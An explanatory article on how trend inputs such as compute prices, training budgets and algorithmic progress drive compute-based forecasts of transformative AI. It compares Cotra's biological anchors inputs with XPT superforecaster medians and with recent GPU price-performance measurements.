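# Reliability of trend inputs in compute-based AI forecasts

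## What are the trend inputs, and how do they produce a date?

Compute-based forecasting is a way to estimate when transformative AI could arrive, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters treat computation ("compute") as the main bottleneck. They estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system, project how much a developer could afford in each coming year, and look for the year when the affordable amount reaches the required amount. Both amounts are measured in FLOP, the number of floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications.

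The projection depends on a few trend inputs, which are the growth rates and starting values the forecaster enters into the model. One is how fast the price of compute falls. Published estimates of the growth rates conflict, and because the rates compound, a modest difference in one of them can shift the forecast date by a decade or more.

Ajeya Cotra built the best-known model of this kind, the biological anchors model, at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2020. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures trends in computing hardware, training costs and algorithms. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) and 89 experts made predictions, some of which overlap with Cotra's inputs.

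### The required and the affordable

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, takes the human brain as evidence that general intelligence is possible and works out how much computation it took to "train" one. There is no single way to count that, so she uses six "anchors". The lifetime anchor counts what one brain computes between birth and the age of 32; after an upward adjustment, since engineers rarely match nature's efficiency, its median is about 10²⁸ FLOP. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The genome anchor and three neural network anchors mostly fall in between. For the neural networks Cotra uses a formula:

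training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it needs to process as much data as a person handles in one second. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network. K·P^α is the number of data points needed to train that many parameters, with K and α taken from scaling experiments. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds that must pass before it becomes clear whether a small change to the model helped or hurt. Cotra centres F on 10¹⁶ and P on 3 × 10¹⁴. She considers anything from one second to several years plausible for H, which she calls her biggest source of uncertainty. Differences in H spread the medians of the three neural network anchors from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP.

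According to Epoch AI's visual summary of the report, Cotra gives the three neural network anchors a combined weight of 65%, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are too low. Together these form the training requirements distribution, which describes how much compute training would take with 2020 algorithms. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that this distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten).

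The other side of the calculation is much simpler:

affordable compute = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

Algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, lowers the compute requirement. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, a system that needed 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020 needs 10³³. The forecaster can instead keep the requirement fixed and multiply the affordable compute by ten, which gives the same date. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a review of the model's hardware side, uses this second method and multiplies together the factors for price, spending and algorithms. Physical compute multiplied by the algorithmic gain is called effective compute.

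The probability that training is affordable by a given year is then the share of the requirements distribution that lies below the affordable amount. Cotra enters a whole distribution for the requirement but only single values for the trend inputs, so the resulting percentages reflect her uncertainty about the requirement but not about prices, budgets or algorithms. She handled uncertainty about those inputs by publishing separate conservative and aggressive versions.

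Other compute-based models share this structure. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws instead of biological anchors, and combines it with projections of algorithmic progress, investment and the cost of compute.

### Cotra's inputs from 2025

Cotra starts her projection in 2025 because she expected training budgets to rise steeply until then and more slowly afterwards. Price-performance, the computation that a dollar buys, begins at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in the 2020 version. The price of a fixed amount of compute then halves every 2.5 years, until price-performance levels off at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, roughly six orders of magnitude higher. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that this is half as many orders of magnitude as computing gained between the 1960s and the 2020s.

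Spending on the most expensive training run begins at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every 2.5 years, though some summaries, including Epoch AI's, give 2 years. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a comparison that Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, explains the difference. Cotra's reasoning leads to a doubling time of 2 years from 2025 to 2040 and slower growth after that, so 2.5 years describes the whole period from 2025 onwards. By 2040, $1 billion grows to about $180 billion if it doubles every 2 years, but to $64 billion if it doubles every 2.5 years. In either case, Cotra caps spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which she assumes will grow by 3% a year. She based this cap on a comparison with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

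She assumes that better algorithms halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. The evolution requirement halves every 2 years and can fall by at most five orders of magnitude, while the lifetime requirement halves every 3.5 years and can fall by at most two. She reasons that if a hypothesis already implies a low training requirement, better algorithms can't reduce it much further.

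Cotra did not present these as careful estimates. Hadshar quotes her as calling the hardware price forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" in the report, and as saying that, of the model's four main components, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. She put most of her effort into the requirements distribution.

### Converting between units

Researchers report the same kind of trend as a doubling time, a percentage a year or a number of OOM a year. For a doubling time of T years:

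- growth factor per year = 2^(1/T)
- OOM a year = 0.301 ÷ T (0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2)
- years to a factor of ten = 3.32 × T

Cotra's inputs convert as follows.

| Input | Doubling or halving time | Growth a year | OOM a year | Years to a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 2.5 years | 32% | 0.12 | 8.3 |
| Spending on the largest run | 2.5 years | 32% | 0.12 | 8.3 |
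| Algorithms, fastest anchors | 2 years | 41% | 0.15 | 6.6 |
| Algorithms, slowest anchor | 3.5 years | 22% | 0.09 | 11.6 |

Price trends are easy to misread because the same trend gives different percentages when measured as price or as compute per dollar. If prices halve every 2.5 years, the price of a fixed amount of compute falls by 24% a year, while compute per dollar rises by 32% a year.

OOM a year is the fair unit for comparing inputs because the inputs multiply, so their logarithms add. Price-performance at 0.12, spending at 0.12 and algorithms at 0.15 make 0.39 OOM a year of growth in effective compute. The same rates as percentages, 32%, 32% and 41%, sum to 105%, but the combined growth is 146% a year. Doubling times mislead because the same change in years can mean very different changes in growth. Lengthening a doubling time from one year to two removes 0.15 OOM a year, as much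 as Cotra's fastest algorithmic trend contributes, while lengthening it from nine years to ten removes 0.003.

### From rates to a year

For example, the medium-horizon neural network anchor has a median requirement of about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. In 2025, a billion dollars buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which is 7.9 OOM below the requirement. If effective compute grows at a constant 0.39 OOM a year, it reaches the requirement in about 20 years (7.9 ÷ 0.39), which gives a date of 2045.

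This leaves out two things that roughly cancel. Algorithms also improve between 2020 and 2025, which would make the crossing about two years earlier. But Cotra limits the algorithmic gain on this anchor to three orders of magnitude, which delays the crossing by about as much.

The limits matter far more at the top of the distribution. For the evolution anchor, the gap in 2025 is 14.4 OOM. Price-performance can close 6.4 of those before it levels off and algorithms can close 5, so the remaining 3 have to come from spending, which requires a single training run that costs a trillion dollars. Growth in Cotra's curves also slows gradually, well before they reach their limits. Once spending reaches its ceiling, it can rise only as fast as the economy, by 0.013 OOM a year instead of 0.12.

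Repeating the calculation across the requirements distribution produces a distribution of dates. Hadshar reports that, with Cotra's best-guess inputs, the probability that the compute is affordable is about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra gave 2050 as her median date for transformative AI in 2020 and moved it to 2040 in 2022. She thought the model overstated the probability of transformative AI by early dates, because regulation or other unforeseen obstacles could delay it even after the compute became affordable. She thought it understated the probability by late dates, because researchers would by then have found cheaper ways to build it.

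### Starting values, growth rates, measurements and forecasts

An error in a starting value throws a projection off by a constant factor, while an error in a growth rate throws it off by more each year. In 2022 Cotra raised her figure for price-performance in 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, a factor of nearly ten. Her old figure used a chip that its successor outperformed by a factor of two to three and rental prices two to three times what large companies pay. It also assumed that training uses a third of a chip's capacity, when half had become typical. At 0.39 OOM a year, a correction of that size brings the crossing forward by about two and a half years for any anchor, as long as the limits don't bind.

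The effect of a different growth rate, by contrast, builds up over time. If the compute price halving time is 4.1 years, as the XPT superforecasters' median predictions imply, price-performance grows by 0.07 OOM a year instead of 0.12. The resulting shortfall is less than a factor of two after five years, but it is as large as Cotra's whole correction after about 21 years and keeps growing.

It also matters whether an input is a measurement of the past or a prediction. Cotra used a lot of judgement to get from one to the other when she estimated how quickly algorithms would improve. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the compute needed for a fixed performance had halved every 16 months, or 0.23 OOM a year. She lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system that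 nobody has trained. The argument is reasonable, but the size of the adjustment was a guess, and she said she expected many readers to want to change it. Later evidence suggests that the adjustment made her forecast too slow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. Even a threefold fall is 0.48 OOM a year, three times Cotra's fastest rate.

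A forecast can also come from combining expected improvements rather than extending a curve. Cotra's hardware appendix does this for roughly the next 20 years, with a factor of 3 from better transistors, 6 from chips designed for deep learning, and three factors of 2 from cheaper manufacturing and operation. These multiply to 144, or about 0.11 OOM a year. That is close to her headline rate, but each factor is an estimate of a future improvement.

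### Four tests of reliability

A reader can compare two estimates of the same input by asking whether each one measures the quantity the model requires, how precise it is, whether it stays about the same when the sample or period changes, and whether the people who made it have been right before.

The first of these comes before the rest, since a precise number is no help if it measures the wrong thing. Moore's law is often misused in this way. It describes the number of transistors on a chip, which doubles about every two years, but a forecaster needs FLOP per dollar, which does not automatically rise with the number of transistors. *Transformative AI and Compute* adds that the law leaves out gains from changes in chip design, such as the move of AI training from general-purpose processors to graphics chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* lists Moore's law at 0.151 OOM a year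 and a historical trend for ordinary processors at 0.130, but the two are not directly comparable because Moore's law is given in operations per second and the processor trend in operations per second per dollar. Spending has a similar problem. Cotra's input covers only the final training run, so a company's total investment in AI cannot be used in its place.

Precision is the easiest property to check when researchers publish an interval. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* uses 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 and finds that the cost of the final training run grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.56. For large-scale systems since September 2015, the estimate is 0.2 OOM a year, with an interval of 0.1 to 0.4. The second interval is very wide for forecasting, because over ten years 0.1 OOM a year multiplies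 the cost by ten and 0.4 multiplies it by ten thousand.

In the same study, restricting the sample to large systems cut the central estimate by more than half, to a value well outside the confidence interval for the full sample. A confidence interval covers the scatter of the data around a trend but not the uncertainty about which systems to include. The choice of period can change the estimate just as much. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found that the cheapest hardware prices were falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every 4 years over the preceding quarter of a century. That is 0.06 to 0.10 OOM a year versus 0.25. Anyone extrapolating to 2050 has to choose between these rates or explain a compromise, and a shorter, more recent period is not automatically the better guide.

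Track records are harder to use, because few of these forecasts have come due and a good record on one kind of question may not carry over to another. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes limited evidence that superforecasters keep their advantage in technical fields like AI or over long ranges. For modellers, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who found that both Cotra and Davidson, the maker of a related model, had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute. Such an error is most informative when broken down by input, since a forecaster can be badly wrong about algorithms and roughly right about chips.

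## Do rival estimates describe the same quantity?

Cotra and the XPT superforecasters give different figures for price-performance, spending and algorithmic progress, partly because they answered different questions. Replacing Cotra's figures with the superforecasters' medians moves her model's median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090. Using the same definitions for both closes much of the gap between their estimates on some inputs, but almost none of it on spending growth.

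### How the superforecasters produced their numbers

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and covered 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. They put the forecasters into teams, whose members exchanged arguments in writing and could revise their numbers until 31 October. Each team then wrote a rationale that summarised its arguments. For the questions that bear on Cotra's model, every forecaster gave 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentile estimates.

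Three questions come close to Cotra's inputs:

- the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of a billion operations per second on a widely used processor, by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050
- the amount spent on compute in the largest AI experiment, by the end of the same three years
- the factor by which training efficiency on ImageNet will have improved over AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, by the end of 2024 and 2030.

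Only 31 or 32 of the 80 superforecasters answered each of these questions. Among the experts, five or six AI specialists did, which Hadshar considered too few to analyse separately. The comparison with Cotra therefore uses the superforecasters' answers.

| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecaster median | XPT range |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ to 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |
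| Compute price halving time | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 to 7.5 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | $70 million to $10 million |
| Spending doubling time | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 to 11.2 years |
| Halving time of compute requirements | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 to 3.4 years |

Cotra's figure for FLOP per dollar is her 2022 revision. The XPT range gives first the value that would bring transformative AI closer, then the value that would delay it. Hadshar built the range from the group's medians for the 5th and 95th percentiles, and treats it as roughly a 90% confidence interval for the median.

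### Prices

Cotra's price-performance estimate is 5.4 times the superforecasters'. She estimates what a large AI company pays for compute, while the XPT organisers asked for a chip's retail price on release. Hadshar thinks the two- to threefold discount for large buyers explains most of the gap. The figures are also a year apart, which accounts for another factor of 1.3 at Cotra's rate of progress. Adjusting for both reduces the gap to a factor of between 1.4 and 2.1.

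At least part of the remaining disagreement is probably due to a mistake rather than a difference of opinion. Many forecasters in one team took their baseline from an outdated Wikipedia article cited in the question, so they predicted future prices worse than those already available. Because five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data, the team concluded in its rationale that its forecast was faulty "for all dates and percentiles".

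The units also differ. The XPT price is for speed, in operations per second, whereas Cotra needs the number of operations a dollar buys. To convert between them, an analyst has to assume how long a processor runs before its owner replaces it. Doubling the assumed lifetime doubles FLOP per dollar but leaves the halving time unchanged, as long as the same lifetime applies in every year. A constant discount for large buyers doesn't change the halving time either. Growth rates are therefore easier to compare than starting values when two sources count differently.

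Some price questions turn out to have no usable answer. In 2018, the public forecasting site Metaculus asked *What will be the lowest tabulated cost of a teraflop*. Forty-seven people submitted predictions, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from about 17 to 42, a fairly narrow range. Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous", so nobody could check whether the forecast was right.

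A constant discount doesn't change a halving time, so it can't explain the gap between 2.5 and 4.1 years. Hadshar attributes the short-run gap to improvements specific to machine learning. Cotra expected a factor of about three from chips in which moving data accounts for less of the cost, and a factor of about two from calculating with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. The XPT question concerned ordinary processors, so the superforecasters had no reason to include either improvement.

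With a halving time of 2.5 years, price-performance grows about 1,000-fold in 25 years. Without the factor of six, it grows 170-fold, which is a halving time of about 3.4 years. By this rough calculation, taking out the factor removes about two-thirds of the gap in OOM a year. The true share is probably smaller, because Cotra expected these gains within five to ten years of 2020 and some of them would have arrived before 2025.

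Forecasters do disagree about how new kinds of hardware will affect price-performance in the longer run. Cotra said she would bet on price-performance eventually rising past the plateau in her model, and mentioned optical computing, which uses light instead of electrical signals. Some XPT forecasters made the same argument, but others pointed to physical limits, a possible war over Taiwan or weak demand for more efficient chips.

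The rates also cover different periods. Hadshar's comparison sets an XPT rate for 2024–2050 against a Cotra rate for 2025–2100, but Cotra's prices don't fall at that rate for the whole period. From 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, price-performance can double only 18 times before it reaches her ceiling of 10²⁴. Over 75 years, that averages one doubling every 4.2 years, almost exactly the XPT figure. Averaging to 2100 would therefore hide the fact that the two sides expect quite different prices in 2050.

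### Spending

Cotra's estimate for the cost of the largest training run is $1 billion in 2025, 29 times the superforecasters' $35 million for 2024. The one-year difference matters much more here than it does for prices, because she assumed spending would double about every six months until 2025. On that path, the largest run in 2024 would cost $250 million, only seven times the superforecasters' figure.

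Cotra also expected the most expensive run to be for an unreleased model, and guessed that such runs cost two to eight times as much as published ones. Unreleased models counted under the XPT rules too, but the forecasters didn't mention them in their rationales. Hadshar could not tell whether they disagreed with Cotra, overlooked unreleased models or misunderstood the rules. If they were thinking only of published models, their $35 million corresponds to between $70 million and $280 million for all models, a range that includes Cotra's $250 million.

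The adjustment does not establish that the two sides agreed. It works only if the forecasters left out unreleased models and if Cotra's guess about those models' cost was near the top of her range. Some rationales also show a different view of the facts. One team wrote that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Cotra wrote in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that a downturn in the technology sector had made a billion-dollar training run by 2025 seem a little less likely.

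Differences of definition explain much less of the gap in spending growth. Cotra assumed that a company had already spent $1 billion on a training run in 2025 and had the prospect of building a transformative model, then estimated how much more it would spend. The superforecasters did not assume this, and many of them applied a modest multiplier to current costs. Removing Cotra's condition would presumably lower her growth rate, but nobody has estimated by how much. Even the fastest XPT doubling time, 6.7 years, is much longer than Cotra's 2.5 years.

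The phrase "largest AI experiment" may also have lowered the long-range forecasts. One team thought developers might move to modular systems, training many parts separately and then combining them. Total spending could then rise a lot while each experiment stayed small. According to another rationale, it might not make sense to speak of a single experiment in 2050, because developers might improve models continually instead of training them in one go. A forecaster with either view could give a low answer and still expect developers to buy enormous amounts of compute for one system, but in Cotra's model a low answer means less compute.

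### Algorithms

Algorithmic progress is the only input on which the superforecasters' median is more aggressive than Cotra's range, but the two estimates are not directly comparable. Cotra lengthened the ImageNet halving time to allow for a general task, while the superforecasters forecast the unadjusted halving time for ImageNet itself.

Hadshar checked how much this matters by applying a similar adjustment to the XPT figure. Cotra never stated the size of her adjustment, so Hadshar guessed that Cotra's fastest halving time was 14 months before it. The adjusted time was 24 months, longer by a factor of 1.7. Multiplying the XPT median by 1.7 gives 2.7 years, close to the middle of Cotra's range.

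The superforecasters' median halving time was 1.6 years, or about 19 months, so they were predicting a slowdown from the 16 months recorded on ImageNet. Some doubted that the past rate could last. One team noticed that OpenAI's public leaderboard for training efficiency had received no submissions, and a forecaster on another team allowed for long periods without improvement because the reference table was rarely updated. Such a forecast is partly about whether anyone will measure progress, which is not an input to Cotra's model.

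The adjustment makes the comparison fair, but it may be in the wrong direction. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites later research in which algorithmic progress appears to be an order of magnitude slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, than on hard ones. Because matching AlexNet is an easy task and advancing the most capable AI systems is a hard one, this argument implies that an analyst should shorten the ImageNet halving time to describe general AI, and that both Cotra's range and the adjusted XPT figure are too slow.

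*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* makes another comparison with the same forecasts, using XPT answers for the algorithmic progress and investment inputs of Epoch AI's model. If both comparisons find the superforecasters more conservative on spending, one does not independently confirm the other, because any problem with the wording of the spending question affects both.

### Rates inferred from two medians

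The XPT organisers never asked anyone how fast prices would halve or spending would double. Hadshar inferred those rates from the group's median forecasts for two different years, which amounts to this formula:

doubling time = years between the forecasts ÷ log₂(later value ÷ earlier value)

The doubling time of FLOP per dollar is the same as the halving time of the price per FLOP. A halving time of 4.1 years gives 6.3 doublings in the 26 years from 2024 to 2050, which would raise FLOP per dollar 81-fold, from 7 × 10¹⁷ to about 5.7 × 10¹⁹.

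However, the starting value was too low. Hadshar compares it with Epoch AI's estimate of about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar for 2023, which is already outside the XPT range for 2024. If we use Epoch AI's figure for 2024 and keep the superforecasters' endpoint, the improvement by 2050 is only 13.5-fold, and the halving time becomes about 6.9 years. Raising the starting value therefore slows the forecast rate of improvement from 0.07 to 0.04 OOM a year.

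When Cotra corrected her starting value in 2022, she kept the 2.5-year halving time, so her projection for 2050 rose by almost a factor of ten. A new starting value moves the endpoint of her forecast because the forecast consists of a starting value and a rate, whereas it changes the rate in the XPT forecast, which consists of two values.

The right correction for the superforecasters depends on how they arrived at their 2050 figures. Some cited a trend of one order of magnitude per decade, or a halving time of three years. Forecasters who extended such a trend from a bad starting value would presumably keep the trend and raise the endpoint. Keeping the 4.1-year rate gives 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar in 2050, six times the original endpoint. Forecasters who reasoned from physical limits would have more reason to keep the endpoint. Since the rationales contain both kinds of argument, the XPT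 evidence supports a halving time of about 4 to 7 years, and readers shouldn't rely much on the precise figure of 4.1.

The problem is worse at the slow end of the XPT range. A starting value of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar and a halving time of 7.5 years lead to about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in 2050, slightly below Epoch AI's estimate for 2023. Measured from a corrected starting value, this forecast implies that prices would not improve for more than 25 years. A war or another catastrophe could cause that, and some forecasters considered such events, but outdated data is probably a large part of the explanation.

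Spending estimates have the same problem. A starting value of $35 million in 2024 and a doubling time of 8.4 years imply that the most expensive run in 2050 will cost only about $300 million. Even the most aggressive XPT inputs reach only about $1 billion by then, the amount Cotra expected by 2025. Hadshar reported in 2023 that the most expensive run to date had already cost more than the $35 million forecast for 2024. If the correct starting value were $100 million, the doubling time would have to be 16 years to reach the same endpoint. If it were $300 million, there would be no growth, so the doubling time would be of no use as an input and the forecast to discuss would be the $300 million for 2050.

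An inferred rate can also obscure changes in growth between the two dates. Hadshar's calculation for prices and spending uses 2024 and 2050 but not the forecasts for 2030. Suppose a forecaster expects spending to rise from $35 million in 2024 to $100 million by 2030 and $300 million by 2050. Spending then doubles every 4 years until 2030 and every 12.6 years after that, but the calculation gives 8.4 years for the whole period. The early rate matters more for a model that may reach its threshold in the 2030s.

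The two medians may come from different forecasters. Suppose three forecasters expect spending to grow from $10 million to $300 million, from $35 million to $1.4 billion, and from $100 million to $200 million. The group medians are $35 million and $300 million, which again gives a doubling time of 8.4 years. But the forecasters individually expect 30-fold, 40-fold and 2-fold growth. The median of those is 30-fold, which gives a doubling time of 5.3 years. Without the individual answers, a reader can't tell how far the XPT's inferred rates differ from what its typical forecaster believed.

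Group medians can contradict each other. In a survey at the end of the XPT, the superforecasters' median forecast gave a 3.75% chance that world output would exceed its previous peak by 15% within a single year by 2070, but a 3% chance by 2100, even though an event can't be less likely over a longer period. The difference is small, but it is a reason not to read much into calculations that combine medians from separate questions.

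Inferred rates are even more sensitive to errors in the starting value when the period is short. Over 26 years, doubling the starting value while keeping the endpoint lengthens the price halving time from 4.1 to 4.9 years. The XPT figure for algorithms covers only the six years from 2024 to 2030, so the same error would lengthen its halving time from 1.6 to 2.2 years. Measured in OOM a year, the change over six years is more than four times as large as the change over 26.

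### Making two estimates comparable

Before deciding which of two estimates to trust, a reader can work through the following steps.

1. Write down exactly what each number counts. For a price, this includes who is buying and what kind of chip. For spending, it includes whether unreleased models count and whether the forecast assumes that something else has already happened.
2. Move both starting values to the same year, and compare growth rates over the same period. When a quantity doubles every six months, a one-year mismatch is a factor of four.
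3. Adjust for the remaining differences of definition, using a range where the size of the adjustment is uncertain. A factor that stays constant over time changes the starting value but not the growth rate.
4. Check whether the forecasters predicted the growth rate directly. If an analyst inferred it from two values, recover both values and replace the earlier one with a measurement if there is one. Then calculate the rate with the original endpoint. If the result is far from the published rate, use the range between them.
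5. Read the forecasters' reasons to find out whether the remaining gap comes from outdated data, a misread question or a different view of the future. Bad data calls for a correction, and only a different view of the future calls for a judgement about whose evidence is better.

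## Which estimate of falling compute prices is most reliable?

In recent measurements of AI chips, the price of compute has halved roughly every 1.7 to 2.6 years. The estimates differ because researchers count different chips, number formats, prices and periods, so the best one depends on its use. For the growth rate in a long-range model of training costs, the best-supported halving time is about 2 years. That figure is for the hardware itself, though, and renting that hardware cost more in 2026 than a year earlier.

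### Estimates before 2023

Developers train most AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), and early estimates of how quickly GPU computing power became cheaper differed by a factor of three. Epoch AI's 2022 review lists price halving times of 1.5 years from the Median Group and 4.4 years from AI Impacts, although both measured 32-bit operations per second per dollar. AI Impacts also found halving times of 3.0 years for 16-bit numbers and 1.8 years for 16-bit operations that combine a multiplication with an addition. Epoch AI had little confidence in these results. It thought the 1.8-year figure rested on only nine data points, and it found problems in the Median Group's estimate, which the group later corrected.

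Epoch AI merged the Median Group's data with an academic dataset and kept 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It divided each chip's 32-bit speed by its price and fitted an exponential trend. The price of compute halved every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. For the 26 GPUs in the sample that AI researchers commonly used, the halving time was 2.07 years (1.54 to 3.13). For the 57 GPUs that were the best of their month, it was 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52).

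Epoch AI estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, and called any doubling time below 2 years implausible. It suspected that the trend for GPUs used in AI looked faster partly because laboratories had switched from middling GPUs to top ones. If so, forecasters could not expect the faster pace to continue once all the laboratories were buying the best chips.

### Two newer measurements

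Epoch AI's 2026 series follows sales instead of product launches. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI calculates:

performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units sold) ÷ Σ(price × units sold)

The sums cover 24 AI chips, so chips with more spending count for more. Performance is measured in bit-operations per second, the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each one. In constant 2025 dollars, the average dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² in late 2025. A trend fitted to the 12 quarters rises by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). At that rate, the price of a given level of performance halves every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3), which Epoch AI would have considered implausible in 2022.

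*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers a much longer period but a narrower set of chips. Its dataset contains 102 data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 by Nvidia, the dominant supplier, with launch prices for 68. Performance per dollar grew by 40.8% a year for 16-bit operations and 31.3% for 32-bit operations, so the price of a given level of performance halved every 2.0 and 2.5 years respectively.

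The doubling times of 1.43 and 1.67 years in this paper's abstract are for chip speed regardless of price, though readers can easily mistake them for doubling times of performance per dollar. Launch prices rose by 14.8% a year over the same period, so performance per dollar grew more slowly than performance.

| Estimate | Sample | Growth a year | Halving time | OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2019 | GPUs, 32-bit | 17% | 4.4 years | 0.07 |
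| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 32-bit | 33% | 2.5 years | 0.12 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in AI, 32-bit | 40% | 2.1 years | 0.15 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years | 0.12 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years | 0.15 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, weighted by sales | 49% | 1.7 years | 0.17 |

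Inflation accounts for part of the gap between the two newest estimates. Epoch AI adjusts prices for inflation, but Del Sozzo and colleagues do not. Without the adjustment, Epoch AI's rate is 45% a year, only four percentage points above their 16-bit rate. Adjusting the 16-bit rate for inflation of 2.5% a year would raise it to about 44% and shorten its halving time to 1.9 years.

Forecasters also have to choose a price index. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses consumer prices, on the grounds that they show what else the money could have bought. Epoch AI uses a producer price index for the data industry in a comparison of leading data-centre hardware. Either index can work in a compute forecast if the forecaster also uses it to adjust the spending input. Otherwise, part of the apparent growth in affordable compute comes from the mismatch.

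### Which chips count, and for how much

A trend fitted to product launches gives every accelerator the same weight, regardless of how many units were sold. Weighting by sales corrects this. In the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia's H100 and the similar H200 accounted for about 70% of the spending in Epoch AI's series, so an average that gave them the same weight as an obscure accelerator would poorly reflect what buyers were getting.

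Sales data also show when buyers receive an improvement. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which succeeded the H100's generation, came out in 2024 but made up only 20% of spending in the last quarter of that year, rising to 79% by late 2025. A forecaster who dates the improvement to the launch assumes developers get cheaper compute several quarters too early.

However, a sales-weighted average also moves when customers change what they buy. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls on China, delivers about a third as much performance per dollar as an H100. It made up about a tenth of spending in late 2024 and had disappeared from the series a year later. That drop would have improved the average even if no chip had got better. American developers would not have bought the H20, so a forecast about them should leave it out.

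Researchers who include a wide range of devices tend to find slower progress. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) reports an Epoch AI estimate equivalent to the price of compute halving every 2.6 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons why their results differ from Epoch AI's 30% figure. First, Epoch AI's database covered 170 devices, including many that AI developers seldom use. Second, Epoch AI tracked ordinary processing cores separately from tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, while Del Sozzo and colleagues use whichever is faster on each chip.

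Del Sozzo and colleagues also discuss an estimate by Baily and colleagues, who included laptop and desktop GPUs and left out tensor cores. They report that the price of compute in that study fell by about 24% a year, which would mean 32% more compute per dollar each year. But in the same study, speeds rose by 23% a year and GPU prices fell by 1%, which would mean only 24% more. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years by the first calculation and every 3.2 years by the second.

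### Number formats and peak speeds

Halving the number of bits used for each number usually doubles the operations a chip can do per second, but makes the results somewhat less accurate. AI developers have moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and increasingly to smaller ones, so the choice of number format can affect the price trend more than the choice of chips does.

Even the label "32-bit" is ambiguous. Epoch AI's hardware data lists Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra at 80 trillion 32-bit operations per second. The highest 32-bit speed in Del Sozzo and colleagues' dataset, also from a Blackwell chip, is 1,125 trillion. Their figure is 14 times higher because they count tensor cores, which take 32-bit inputs but calculate in a shorter format.

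For training, the 16-bit trend is closer to what developers do, but part of it came from changes that Nvidia can't repeat. Its GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use 32-bit speeds for older chips. They estimate that 16-bit hardware and then tensor cores raised performance roughly tenfold. Spread over 18 years, that gain accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.15 OOM a year in their 16-bit trend. Without another such gain, the price of compute would halve about every 3.2 years by this rough calculation. Del Sozzo and colleagues also doubt that the trend will continue at its past rate.

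The fastest published trends depend heavily on changes in number format. Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, describes a thousandfold gain in AI performance between 2016 and 2024, or 138% a year. The comparison starts with 16-bit operations and ends with 4-bit ones, which accounts for a factor of about four. It also assumes sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the speed when at least half the numbers in a calculation are zeros. Without these two factors, growth in speed drops to about 84% a year, before accounting for price.

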